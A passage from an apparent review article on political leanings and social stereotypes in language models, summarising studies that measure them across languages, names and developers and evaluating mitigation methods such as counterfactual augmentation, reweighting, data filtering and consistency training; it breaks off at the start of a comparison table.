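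The researchers then tested for explicit political stereotypes by telling the model in English to answer as, say, a "French speaking person", and for implicit ones by giving it the test in French without mentioning who was answering. Changing the language often had the larger effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores hardly changed when it played a French speaker, but in French its economic score rose by 0.24 and its social score by 0.22. GPT-4.1 mini's scores changed most in Czech, by 0.49 on the economic scale and 0.57 on the social scale, about twice as much as when it played a Czech speaker in English.

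Löhr and colleagues describe such changes as shifts to the authoritarian right, but GPT-4.1 mini started so far left that its economic score in Czech was still about −0.33. The shift is also ambiguous because random answers bring the score close to zero, as they do with stance scores. GPT-4.1 mini would therefore seem to move right even if it were merely less consistent in Czech. Reversing the wording of each statement, as Ceron and colleagues did, would show whether Czech changes the model's politics or just its reliability.

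In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, rather than answer questionnaires. Half of the issues concerned the United States and came from Chinese news, and half concerned China and came from American news. Each model received 18,000 prompts in English and 18,000 in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the issue. The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones.

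| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen 3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese, as the work on state-controlled news would predict. The results on American issues are harder to explain. If Chinese-language text is more critical of the United States, every model should become more critical in Chinese, but only the two Chinese models did, and the American ones became more favourable.

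The choice of issues may be part of the reason. One of the "US issues" is China and Russia strengthening ties in opposition to the United States, so a favourable text on it isn't pro-American. For both American models, this was among the five US issues on which their texts differed most between the two languages. On US policy towards Taiwan, the Chinese models were more critical in Chinese, as expected.

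Across all 60 issues, answers differed slightly more by the language of the prompt than by the country of the developer. Lim and Röttger measured both differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution, and got averages of 0.066 for language and 0.056 for country. They stress that a developer's country includes many factors, such as its corpus and its post-training, which their design can't separate.

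### Developers' own tests

Companies now publish political tests of their own products. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

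The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. Most conversations aren't political, though, so that figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political ones.

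The score doesn't record which side an answer favours, so it can't confirm or refute a leftward leaning. The only hint of a direction is that charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may have learned from more left-leaning text and so continue it more readily, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as a request to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for its Republican counterpart. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful and thorough. Six models had these scores:

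| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that acknowledge the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

In an April 2026 update on elections, Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

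The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. The models also ran under different conditions, with Claude, Grok and Llama given their companies' system prompts (standing instructions) and GPT-5 and Gemini given none.

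A model can score high on this test even if its training corpus is lopsided. If it has learned from three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, it has still seen plenty of both and can write a competent essay for either side on request. But the opinion it offers when nobody asks for a side may still lean left. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' discussions of contentious topics.

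For current events, training data may matter less than search results. In Anthropic's tests with more than 600 prompts about the 2026 midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time.

### Trust between named strangers

Most audits of how models judge people change only the names. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (Wei, Carvalho and Stamper, 2024) used a game from economics. An investor with $10 decides how much to pass to a trustee, who has $2. A banker triples the amount, and the trustee may send some of it back. The researchers gave the players titles and surnames, such as Ms. Lopez and Mr. Tsosie, and had small open models predict the investment. Each prediction was the average of all amounts from $0 to $10, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned them. For example, 60% on $5 and 40%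 on $4 gives $4.60.

With White men as investors, the trustee's gender and race, as suggested by names, each affected how much Llama 2 and Mistral predicted the investor would give, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had a much more visible effect on the general level of trust. Both base models predicted between $4 and $5 on average, and tuning raised Llama 2's average to between $7 and $8 but lowered Mistral's to between $1 and $2.

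A third model, Phi-2, predicted that Asian women would invest more in women than in men, whatever the trustees' race. The difference was largest for Hispanic trustees, at 1.6 standard deviations. This is a small difference in dollars, because the standard deviation here measures how much the predictions vary between pairs of names, and they vary little. In the examples that Wei and colleagues print for White men investing in Black women, all the predictions lie between $4.36 and $5.13.

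Frequency, rather than trust, could explain some of the racial differences. Wei and colleagues chose their final names by how confidently each model linked them to a race, and didn't match them for frequency. In the 2010 US census, 1.6 million people had the surname Williams, one of their leading candidates for a Black surname, while 17,553 had the Native American surname Begay. The gender effect is less open to this objection because the titles "Mr." and "Ms." convey the gender.

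The models were also predicting what other people would do. If real investors trust some groups less, a model that predicted their behavior accurately would show the same pattern, even if it didn't treat anyone unfairly itself.

### Who counts as a couple

In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) gave three small models conversations from film scripts, with the characters' names replaced, and asked how the two speakers were related. They measured recall, the share of romantic conversations that each model recognised as romantic.

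In otherwise identical conversations, the models recognised romance less often when both names were typical of the same sex, and least often when both were men's names. Recall was also lower for pairs with an Asian name, and in Llama 2 7B it fell to 0.68 when both names were Asian. The researchers found no strong evidence of prejudice against interracial couples, since recall for mixed pairs without an Asian name was about as high as for pairs of one race.

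A frequency account predicts the first result well. Suppose that, in the texts a model has learned from, half of the conversations between a man and a woman are romantic but only a tenth of those between two men are. If the words of a conversation are four times as likely between lovers as between other people, Bayes' rule gives a probability of romance of

$$\frac{4\times0.5}{4\times0.5+0.5}=80\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{4\times0.1}{4\times0.1+0.9}=31\%$$

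The model would call the first pair lovers and the second pair friends. These proportions are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones in the models' corpora, but their direction is hardly in doubt. By following the odds in its corpus, the model would misread gay couples. Women's names also raised recall when the other speaker was just "X", which suggests that the models associate women with romance in general.

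The result for Asian names seems to have a different cause. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a name's gender from Llama 2's internal vectors. It was right for 99.9% of White names and 96.4% of Black ones, but for only 53.3% of Asian ones, no better than always guessing the more common gender. If the vectors don't distinguish men's names from women's, the model can't use the association between man-woman pairs and romance. Asian names therefore seem to lower recall because the model has learned too little about them, not necessarily because it has learned anything negative.

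All the romantic conversations in the test were originally between a man and a woman, so the study can't show how models interpret dialogue written for a same-sex couple.

### Who is right in a couple's argument

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, wrote 29 disagreements between spouses, on subjects such as childcare, money and sex. In one, a spouse wants to invite friends over and the other says there is no time. The researchers filled in men's names such as Henry, women's names such as Emma, and gender-neutral names such as Robin and Onyx, then told 13 models to choose who was right.

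They scored each answer −1 if the model chose the first spouse and 1 if it chose the second, then subtracted the average with the woman first from the average with the man first. A model that prefers whoever comes first, regardless of gender, gets zero. If the model sides with the woman in a share *p* of cases across the two orders, this difference is 4*p* − 2, so *p* can be recovered from it. These are the shares for some of the models:

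| Model | Woman over man | Woman over neutral name | Neutral name over man |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 68% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| Average of all 13 | 64% | 61% | 59% |

All 13 models favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. Name frequency doesn't predict this order. The men's and women's names all came from the 20 most popular for American babies in 2022, while neutral names such as Lowen and Onyx are much rarer. If the models favoured either common or rare names, the neutral names would come at one end of the order, not in the middle.

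Levy and colleagues suggest that the models treat relationships as a female domain because people associate household and family with women. This explanation relies on co-occurrence, so if it is right, the preference for women should be strongest on the most domestic subjects. The results fit only partly. Models sided with the woman over the man in 67% of disputes about childcare and 59% of those about money, as expected. But the figure for cooking was also 59%, and the highest, 71%, was for disputes about friends. Some subjects had only two or three scenarios, so these differences are rough.

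A bias in how people write about couples' quarrels would explain the order better. In advice columns and forum posts, for example, writers may blame the husband more often than the wife. A model that learned this would favour women directly, and neutral names would fall in between because they could belong to either sex. Nobody has counted such verdicts in a corpus, and Levy and colleagues didn't examine training data.

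On average, women beat men by 14 percentage points. If models treated neutral names as a fixed midpoint, those names would lose to women and beat men by about 7 points each. The actual gaps are 11 and 9 points, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a model may read a neutral name as a man's beside Emma and as a woman's beside Henry.

Later training is another possible explanation, because developers may have taught models to avoid demeaning women, but the study's evidence is inconclusive. Levy and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces the bias, based mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo being less biased than two older OpenAI models. Across all 13 models, those with safety training have a lower average bias score (0.38) than those without (0.52). But when those two older models are excluded, the average for models without safety training falls to 0.33, which is lower than the average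 for models with it.

### Who seems likeable

A newer study, *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the preference for women. Models read descriptions of people and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likeable they seemed and how easy it would be to get on with them. In one experiment, 14 models rated six employees, then rated the same descriptions with the genders of the names and pronouns swapped. The averages were 4.22 and 4.21. A group of 198 people also showed no significant effect of gender.

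This comparison can't detect a general preference for women, though. The original six descriptions had equal numbers of men and women, so the swapped versions did too. If every model gave every woman an extra half point, both averages would rise by the same amount and the difference would still be zero.

A second test avoids the problem. The models rated one description of a person named Alex Wilson with different pronouns. Their average ratings were 5.39 for "he", 5.28 for "she" and 5.32 for "they", which don't differ significantly. This is evidence against a large preference for women, but it comes from a single description. A slight preference can also decide a forced choice between two people while barely changing a score out of seven when each is rated alone, so both studies' results could be correct for their own tasks.

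Mahmud and colleagues found that models and people ranked the six employees in nearly the same order, but the models rated the attractive ones about half a point higher than people did and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. This exaggeration resembles text-davinci-003's near-certainty on survey questions, though the study doesn't identify what caused the exaggeration.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

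A model might never write that women make better parents than men, yet choose Sarah over Carlos when asked who would be the better nanny. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Bai and colleagues studied this kind of gap using an association test in which models pair words such as "home" and "career" with Julia or Ben. Abramski and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that even models with little or no explicit bias can show implicit bias in their answers and decisions.

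The frequency account can explain this in the same way as the fact-checked claim about immigrants. On this view, the answer depends on the context, and the model isn't hiding a belief when it answers politely. A direct question about whether women are worse at science makes a denial likely, because denials often follow such questions and post-training adds more of them. A list of words to pair with names doesn't prompt those denials, so the associations from pre-training have more influence on the answer.

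The test may exaggerate the gap, however. A model that has to assign "home" to either Julia or Ben can't answer that the word fits both. Even a person who rejects the stereotype might choose Julia if they thought the task was about convention. The choice shows that the model has learned the stereotype, but a decision such as whom to hire as a nanny is needed to show that the model acts on it.

### Annotators, companies, personas and facts

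A chatbot's politics could also come from the people who rate its answers. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, many of whom were young and college-educated. Almost none of those raters was 65 or older, and all the models matched older people badly. These included base models, which had learned nothing from raters, so the raters can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's production data is also private, and the raters for its commercial models may have been different people from those in the paper.

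Companies can also shape answers deliberately. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar notes that models can take on the opinions of the companies as well as those of the raters. Anthropic has published some of the traits it rewards in training, such as trying to answer in a way that doesn't identify the model as conservative or liberal. It also found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Political pressure gives companies a reason to shape answers. Fortune (2025) presented the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" as background to Anthropic's test. Lim and Röttger mention a more direct case, in which DeepSeek first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them.

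The assistant's persona, the kind of speaker it has learned to be, is harder to separate from policy, because companies write much of it. If persona alone determined a model's politics, telling the model to be someone else should change them completely, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Löhr and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as a white person, its economic score moved from −0.81 to about −0.20. The two Llama models' scores hardly changed, whatever gender or ethnicity they were told to adopt. In the 2023 study, most models came closer to a group's opinions when told to answer as a member of it, but they still matched some groups better than others.

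A chatbot might also lean left on some questions because the evidence supports the left's position. An accurate answer about the causes of climate change will agree more with one American party than the other. But facts don't depend on the language of the question, so they can't explain why GPT-4o mini writes favourably about China's policies in Chinese and critically in English. They also can't explain near-total approval of a president, or a verdict in a marital dispute that changes with the names. Facts could still explain part of the agreement among the eight models that Löhr and colleagues tested. None of these audits sorted its questions by how far evidence could settle them.

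An experiment could separate most of these causes by changing one at a time. Researchers would train two base models that differ only in the politics of their corpora, then turn each into several assistants using the same prompts but ratings from liberal annotators, conservative annotators or a mixture. They would test every assistant with and without a company's instructions, and in more than one persona. The assistants should differ mainly by corpus if frequency in pre-training matters most, and mainly by who rated the answers if annotators matter most. If company policy has an effect, the same assistant should answer differently with and without the instructions.

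Testing the role of facts requires different questions, including some where good evidence supports a claim more popular with the right. A model that follows evidence should accept those claims too. If it rejects them whenever most of its training text contradicts them, frequency is the better explanation.

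## Methods to reduce the leanings and how well they work

Developers can try to reduce a leaning by changing the training text, how the model learns from it, or the training that follows. For any of these methods, they first have to decide what the model should do instead.

### Competing targets

Developers could aim for a corpus with equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text. They can check this before training, and it would stop a model from learning one side's arguments better merely because that side writes more. But a single correction can't balance every issue. The Pile has 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Suppose its developers counted each right-leaning document 2.55 times, and suppose the left-right labels also predict each document's position on single policies. The stance score for environmental protection would fall from 0.54 to 0.14, but the score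 for restrictive migration policy would go from −0.07, a nearly even split, to 0.37, a clear majority for restriction.

Ceron and colleagues measured these imbalances but don't recommend correcting them by giving every opinion equal room, because doing so could violate constitutions or human rights. They ask developers to document what a corpus contains so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source. Their objection is weaker if only mainstream positions are balanced, such as those on taxation, but someone would still have to decide which positions are mainstream.

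Matching public opinion would move that decision from developers to voters. However, publics differ between countries, majorities can be wrong about facts, and a single answer can't represent a public that is split 54% to 46%. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions an alternative, a citizens' assembly, in which a small group of randomly selected people deliberate before recommending a policy. The paper cites earlier work that simulated such an assembly with language models, which could reintroduce the models' own leanings.

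The researchers' own method aims at equal treatment of mirrored requests. A model that writes a strong case against capitalism when asked should write an equally strong one against socialism. Users on both sides then get the same service, and nobody has to decide which system is better. But the method requires requests that really mirror each other. The researchers' 50 pairs include socialism and capitalism, but also less obvious opposites, such as empathy and logic, or Whole Foods (a supermarket chain) and Cracker Barrel (a restaurant chain).

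Factual accuracy can be a reason to treat two requests differently. If the evidence supports one claim but not its counterpart, arguing equally persuasively for both will mislead some readers. Phan and colleagues list this problem, "false balance", as a manipulation technique. They also cite a 2024 study by Fulay and others in which training models to be truthful moved them to the left. A developer who wants both accuracy and political symmetry may therefore have to give up some of one. Accuracy also can't settle questions of value, such as how much inequality is acceptable.

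*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model can't be fully neutral, because every response to a political topic involves some position and doing nothing can also favour a side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) compares this argument with the philosopher John Rawls's view that institutions such as schools can't be neutral in their effects, whatever their aims. The first paper proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, at three levels. In a single answer, a model can decline to take a side or set out several reasonable views. A whole system can apply the same rule to all sides, and a market can offer models with different leanings. Tests on nine models with 7,314 political queries found trade-offs between usefulness, safety, fairness and users' control.

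### Adding counterfactual sentences

For stereotypes the target is less disputed, and the best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation. Software copies sentences from a corpus and swaps the words that refer to a group:

- Original: "The doctor said he would be late."
- Copy: "The doctor said she would be late."

The model trains on both the original sentence and its swapped copy in the two-sided form, and only on the copy in the one-sided form. Suppose "doctor" shares 80 text windows with "he" and 20 with "she". Adding a swapped copy of every window gives 100 of each. If the software does this across the whole corpus, "he" and "she" also become equally common, so the association gap for "doctor" falls to zero. The one-sided form uses only the copies, which contain 20 windows with "he" and 80 with "she". This may help correct a model that has already learned from the originals, but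 it can also overshoot, as the pronoun swap did in the largest Pythia model.

The swap changes only words on a list. If writers often mention doctors near golf, and golf near men's names, an indirect association between doctors and men remains unless the software also swaps the names. The swap also produces some absurd sentences, such as "He gave birth to twins."

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, address a further cost. Fine-tuning on crude copies moves a model's word statistics away from those it learned in pre-training, which can make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Their method has four steps:

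1. Swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. Have a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each copy with more context.
3. Discard the rewritten sentences that the smaller model finds most ambiguous, for example the worst 30%.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

The third step measures ambiguity by sampling several rephrasings of a sentence, grouping those with the same meaning, and checking how widely the probability spreads across the groups. The reported results show less gender bias on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs without a loss of language ability in five models, the largest with about a billion parameters. The rewriting is risky because the larger model can add its own associations along with the context.

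*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested augmentation during pre-training, using models that take only about 30 hours of GPU time to train. Swapping reduced bias but could slow learning. Perturbation augmentation, which changes references to social groups more flexibly, reduced bias further without harming performance. Further experiments suggested that the gains came mainly from correcting gender imbalance and toxic language, not from incidental changes to the corpus.

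### Giving some text more weight

For political arguments, developers can use reweighting, which leaves each text as it is but makes some texts count for more in the loss. If 70 writers continue a sentence with A and 30 with B, and each B has weight *w*, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of

$$q=\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3w}$$

With *w* = 7/3, this is 0.5. Repeating a document has much the same effect as giving it more weight.

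In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, built at the Latvian company Tilde. To balance the languages, they repeated text in the smaller ones up to 2.5 times. They stayed below three or four repetitions because a model is more likely to memorise text beyond that point. In Latvian, the model made fewer than one language error per 100 words, compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2, though TildeOpen's tokenizer and training schedule probably helped too.

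Balancing political text in this way would be harder. The Pile would need about 2.55 copies of each right-leaning document, just above Tilde's limit, and OLMo 3's fine-tuning data would need more than six. Developers could discard left-leaning text instead, but they would have to remove about 61% of it from the Pile. Bergmanis and colleagues tested how well their model handles languages, so their results don't show whether weighting changes the political leaning of its output.

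### Filtering out harmful text

Many developers already remove text they consider harmful. Filtering can change a model's leanings, as it did when Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI, but it can also change which people a corpus mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They matched the names in each sample to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They call people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans "post-colonial".

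| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
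| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful language. In every comparison but one, which was a tie, they removed a larger share of women's mentions than of men's from the same background. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented, but the effect on the overall balance is small. The C4 word list had the largest effect of the five, lowering women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The last two filters select for quality and raised women's share to 22.1% and 24.7%.

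The effect of filtering may depend more on which women the filters remove from the data than on how many. The C4 list mostly catches words about sex, and among Western women, it and the other harm filters most often removed sentences about pornographic actors. Removing those sentences makes the women's names rarer, but it could also weaken an association between women and sex. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train any models, so they can't say which effect would be stronger.

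The harm filters also often flag different sentences. The classifier used for the Pile flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Quality filters can't replace harm filters, since the one based on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

### Filtering out Russian state propaganda

Bergmanis and colleagues also filtered for politics by removing websites on public and custom blacklists. These included outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of sites that published more than 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. Investigators believe the network mainly aims to get its articles into models' training data, not to reach human readers. In an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, although some of those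 answers could have come from web searches.

Propaganda remained in the Russian text, so the researchers sorted that text by topic into 200 clusters. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents. They justify treating Russian differently by citing Russian law, which can punish public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts favourable speech about LGBT people. How often a view on these subjects appears in Russian web text is therefore a poor guide to how many Russians hold it.

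Bergmanis and colleagues explain why the text is one-sided, but their filter selects by topic rather than opinion, so it removes independent reporting and criticism of the war along with the propaganda. They accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, for example from discussion forums.

Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. The researchers did not test the model for political or social bias, because most existing tests are in English and reflect American culture. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training a second model without the filter would have cost too much, but researchers could get a first answer from two smaller models, one trained with the filter and one without. They could ask both about the war in Russian and in another language, as Waight and colleagues did with China.

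### Spreading the learning signal to similar words

Developers can also leave the corpus alone and change the loss. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) starts from the fact that rare words receive few updates during training. Its method, Syntactic Smoothing, shares each update with words that play a similar grammatical role. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the token that appears in the text, *j*, and 0 for all others. Syntactic Smoothing uses

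$$t_i=\begin{cases}1-\alpha & \text{if } i=j\\[4pt] \alpha\,\dfrac{s(i,j)}{\sum_k s(i,k)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s(i,j)* measures how similarly two tokens divide their appearances among 12 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. With *α* = 0.5, half of the signal goes to other tokens.

The researchers tested a small model, trained on about 10 million tokens, on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. They defined frequency bias as the model's accuracy when common words favour the correct sentence minus its accuracy when they favour the incorrect one. Ordinary training gave a bias of 9.8 percentage points, and Syntactic Smoothing with *α* = 0.5 gave −0.2. Sharing the signal equally among all tokens, regardless of grammar, left a bias of 2.7 points. When the researchers gradually reduced *α* from 0.5 to zero during training, the bias was 5.7 points, which suggests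 that ordinary training brings the bias back.

The method did little harm to the model's general language ability. Overall accuracy on the grammar test rose from 71.4% to 72.1%, and the model did about as well as before on three of four other language tasks but lost 2.4 points on the fourth.

The study didn't test social bias. The researchers suspect that their method might help with the names of women and non-white people, which tend to be rare in datasets. The method is less likely to remove a stereotype, because "lazy" and "diligent" are both adjectives. Suppose 1,000 equally similar adjectives can follow "Italians are", and "lazy" does so 4% of the time and "diligent" 1%. With *α* = 0.5, each keeps half its share and gains about 0.05 percentage points from the other adjectives, which gives 2.05% and 0.55%. "Lazy" would still be about 3.7 times as likely as "diligent", down from 4 times.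 An adjective that never follows "Italians are" in the corpus would gain far more in relative terms, rising from zero to 0.05%.

### Training for consistency between political sides

Phan and colleagues work on models after pre-training. They study covert bias, which a reader can't easily notice in a single answer, such as adding warnings to only one side's arguments. To measure it, they ask a model to argue that each subject in their 50 pairs is good, bad, right or wrong. They word each of these four requests in five ways, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests.

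To measure sentiment consistency, GPT-5.5 compares the two answers in each pair for differences in framing and tone. For helpfulness consistency, it rates how well each answer does what the user asked, and the score is the average rating. Despite its name, this second score doesn't measure consistency, because a model that helped fully with every left-wing subject and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that gave both sides partial help.

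The researchers trained Qwen 3 14B on about 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half asked the model to say how good or bad something is. The others asked for general information about a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. During training, it placed the model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between them. The reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* was

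$$r(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}r_{\text{help}}(h) & \text{if the prompt asks for one side}\\ r_{\text{bias}}(b)\times r_{\text{aux}}(h_{\text{aux}}) & \text{if it asks about a topic}\end{cases}$$

where *h* and *h*_aux are ratings of helpfulness and *b* is the position on the scale. The bias term is highest at the midpoint, 3. Multiplying it by helpfulness means that the model gains little from a balanced answer that avoids the question.

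The table compares the result with other models. The last column comes from Anthropic's public test of even-handedness, which uses different prompts.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen 3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
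| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The even-handedness result is the most convincing, because the test compares the two sides directly and the model wasn't trained on its prompts. Instructions alone had less effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

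The method takes the midpoint between Gemini's left-wing and right-wing reference answers as the centre. If the right-wing answers were more extreme than the left-wing ones, that midpoint would be too far right, and the model would be trained towards it. Phan and colleagues audited several models before choosing Gemini to write the references, but they haven't tried references written and labelled by people. The reward also has no separate term for accuracy, so it could favour a midpoint answer even where the evidence supports one side.

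### Five techniques from psychology

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapt techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Each has three steps, which the researchers illustrate with the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders:

- **Stereotype replacement:** recognise the stereotype, consider why it is inaccurate, and replace it with a judgment based on skill and experience.
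- **Counter-stereotypical imaging:** recognise the stereotype, think of someone who contradicts it, such as Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, and add details about her.
- **Individuation:** turn from the group to a person, gather facts about her, and adjust the judgment.
- **Perspective-taking:** adopt the viewpoint of a woman in charge, imagine how people treat her, and use that in the answer.
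- **Positive contact:** recall a good experience with a woman who led a team, describe it, and use it to question the stereotype.

A language model has no such experience to recall, so in the last technique it generates a fictional one. Raj and colleagues don't claim that models reduce prejudice the way people do.

The techniques were applied in three ways. "Show" puts the steps in the prompt, with or without a worked example. "Train" fine-tunes the model on 500 examples of the techniques and 100 ordinary instructions. "Revise" has the model answer normally and then use the steps to rewrite its answer, which takes more computing time.

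The researchers compared these with 11 earlier methods on three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five tests, including CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ, and scored bias as the distance from the result expected of an unbiased model. Revise alone and Revise combined with Train had the two best average ranks on every model. Train alone helped only a little. Average ranks don't show the size of a lead, and the best earlier methods came closer on Llama 3.3 70B.

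A model that answered at random would also look unbiased on several of these tests, so the researchers also measured reasoning with three sets of multiple-choice questions. Their best result combined an average bias of 2% with 90% accuracy on these questions. Some earlier methods had similarly low bias but much lower accuracy. With nearly every version of the new method, Qwen reasoned at least as well as it did unmodified. The main exception was Show with one worked example, which lowered accuracy on one set.

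All five techniques reduced bias by similar amounts. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the psychological approach as a whole. It could also mean that the choice of technique matters little and most of the benefit comes from making the model examine a stereotype before it answers.

### Changing an association or only its expression

Revise, the method with the strongest results in *Debias It Yourself*, doesn't change the model's weights, so the associations the model learned must still be there. It changes only how the model expresses a stereotype. This may be enough for a person who reads only the revised answer, but it wouldn't help an employer who skips the revision step or uses the model's probabilities to rank applicants.

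Training could change the associations, but lower scores don't prove that it has. Raj and colleagues say they can't tell whether their method changes how a model processes social information or only makes its answers fit the tests. Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training left the internal representation of stereotypes almost unchanged, and both consistency training and Train use a light form of fine-tuning. Researchers could train the corrected model further on unrelated text to see whether the old leaning comes back, since inherited preferences can leave traces after new ones replace them.

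Editing a model's internal state isn't necessarily more thorough. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, describe a method that finds a direction **v** separating phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtracts that part of the hidden state **h**:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **v** has length 1. In earlier work, Gonen and Goldberg found that word vectors treated in this way still cluster by stereotype. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" could remain close to each other after losing their direct link to "she", and a model could still use that closeness.

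Changing the training corpus is the most promising way to alter an association because it changes what the model learns. Hu and colleagues used this approach successfully in experiments that removed hostile sentences from partisan tweets, though indirect associations can survive such changes.

### Effects on other leanings

The methods can't be ranked against each other, because researchers tested them on different leanings and on models of very different sizes.

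| Method | Largest model | What the researchers measured |
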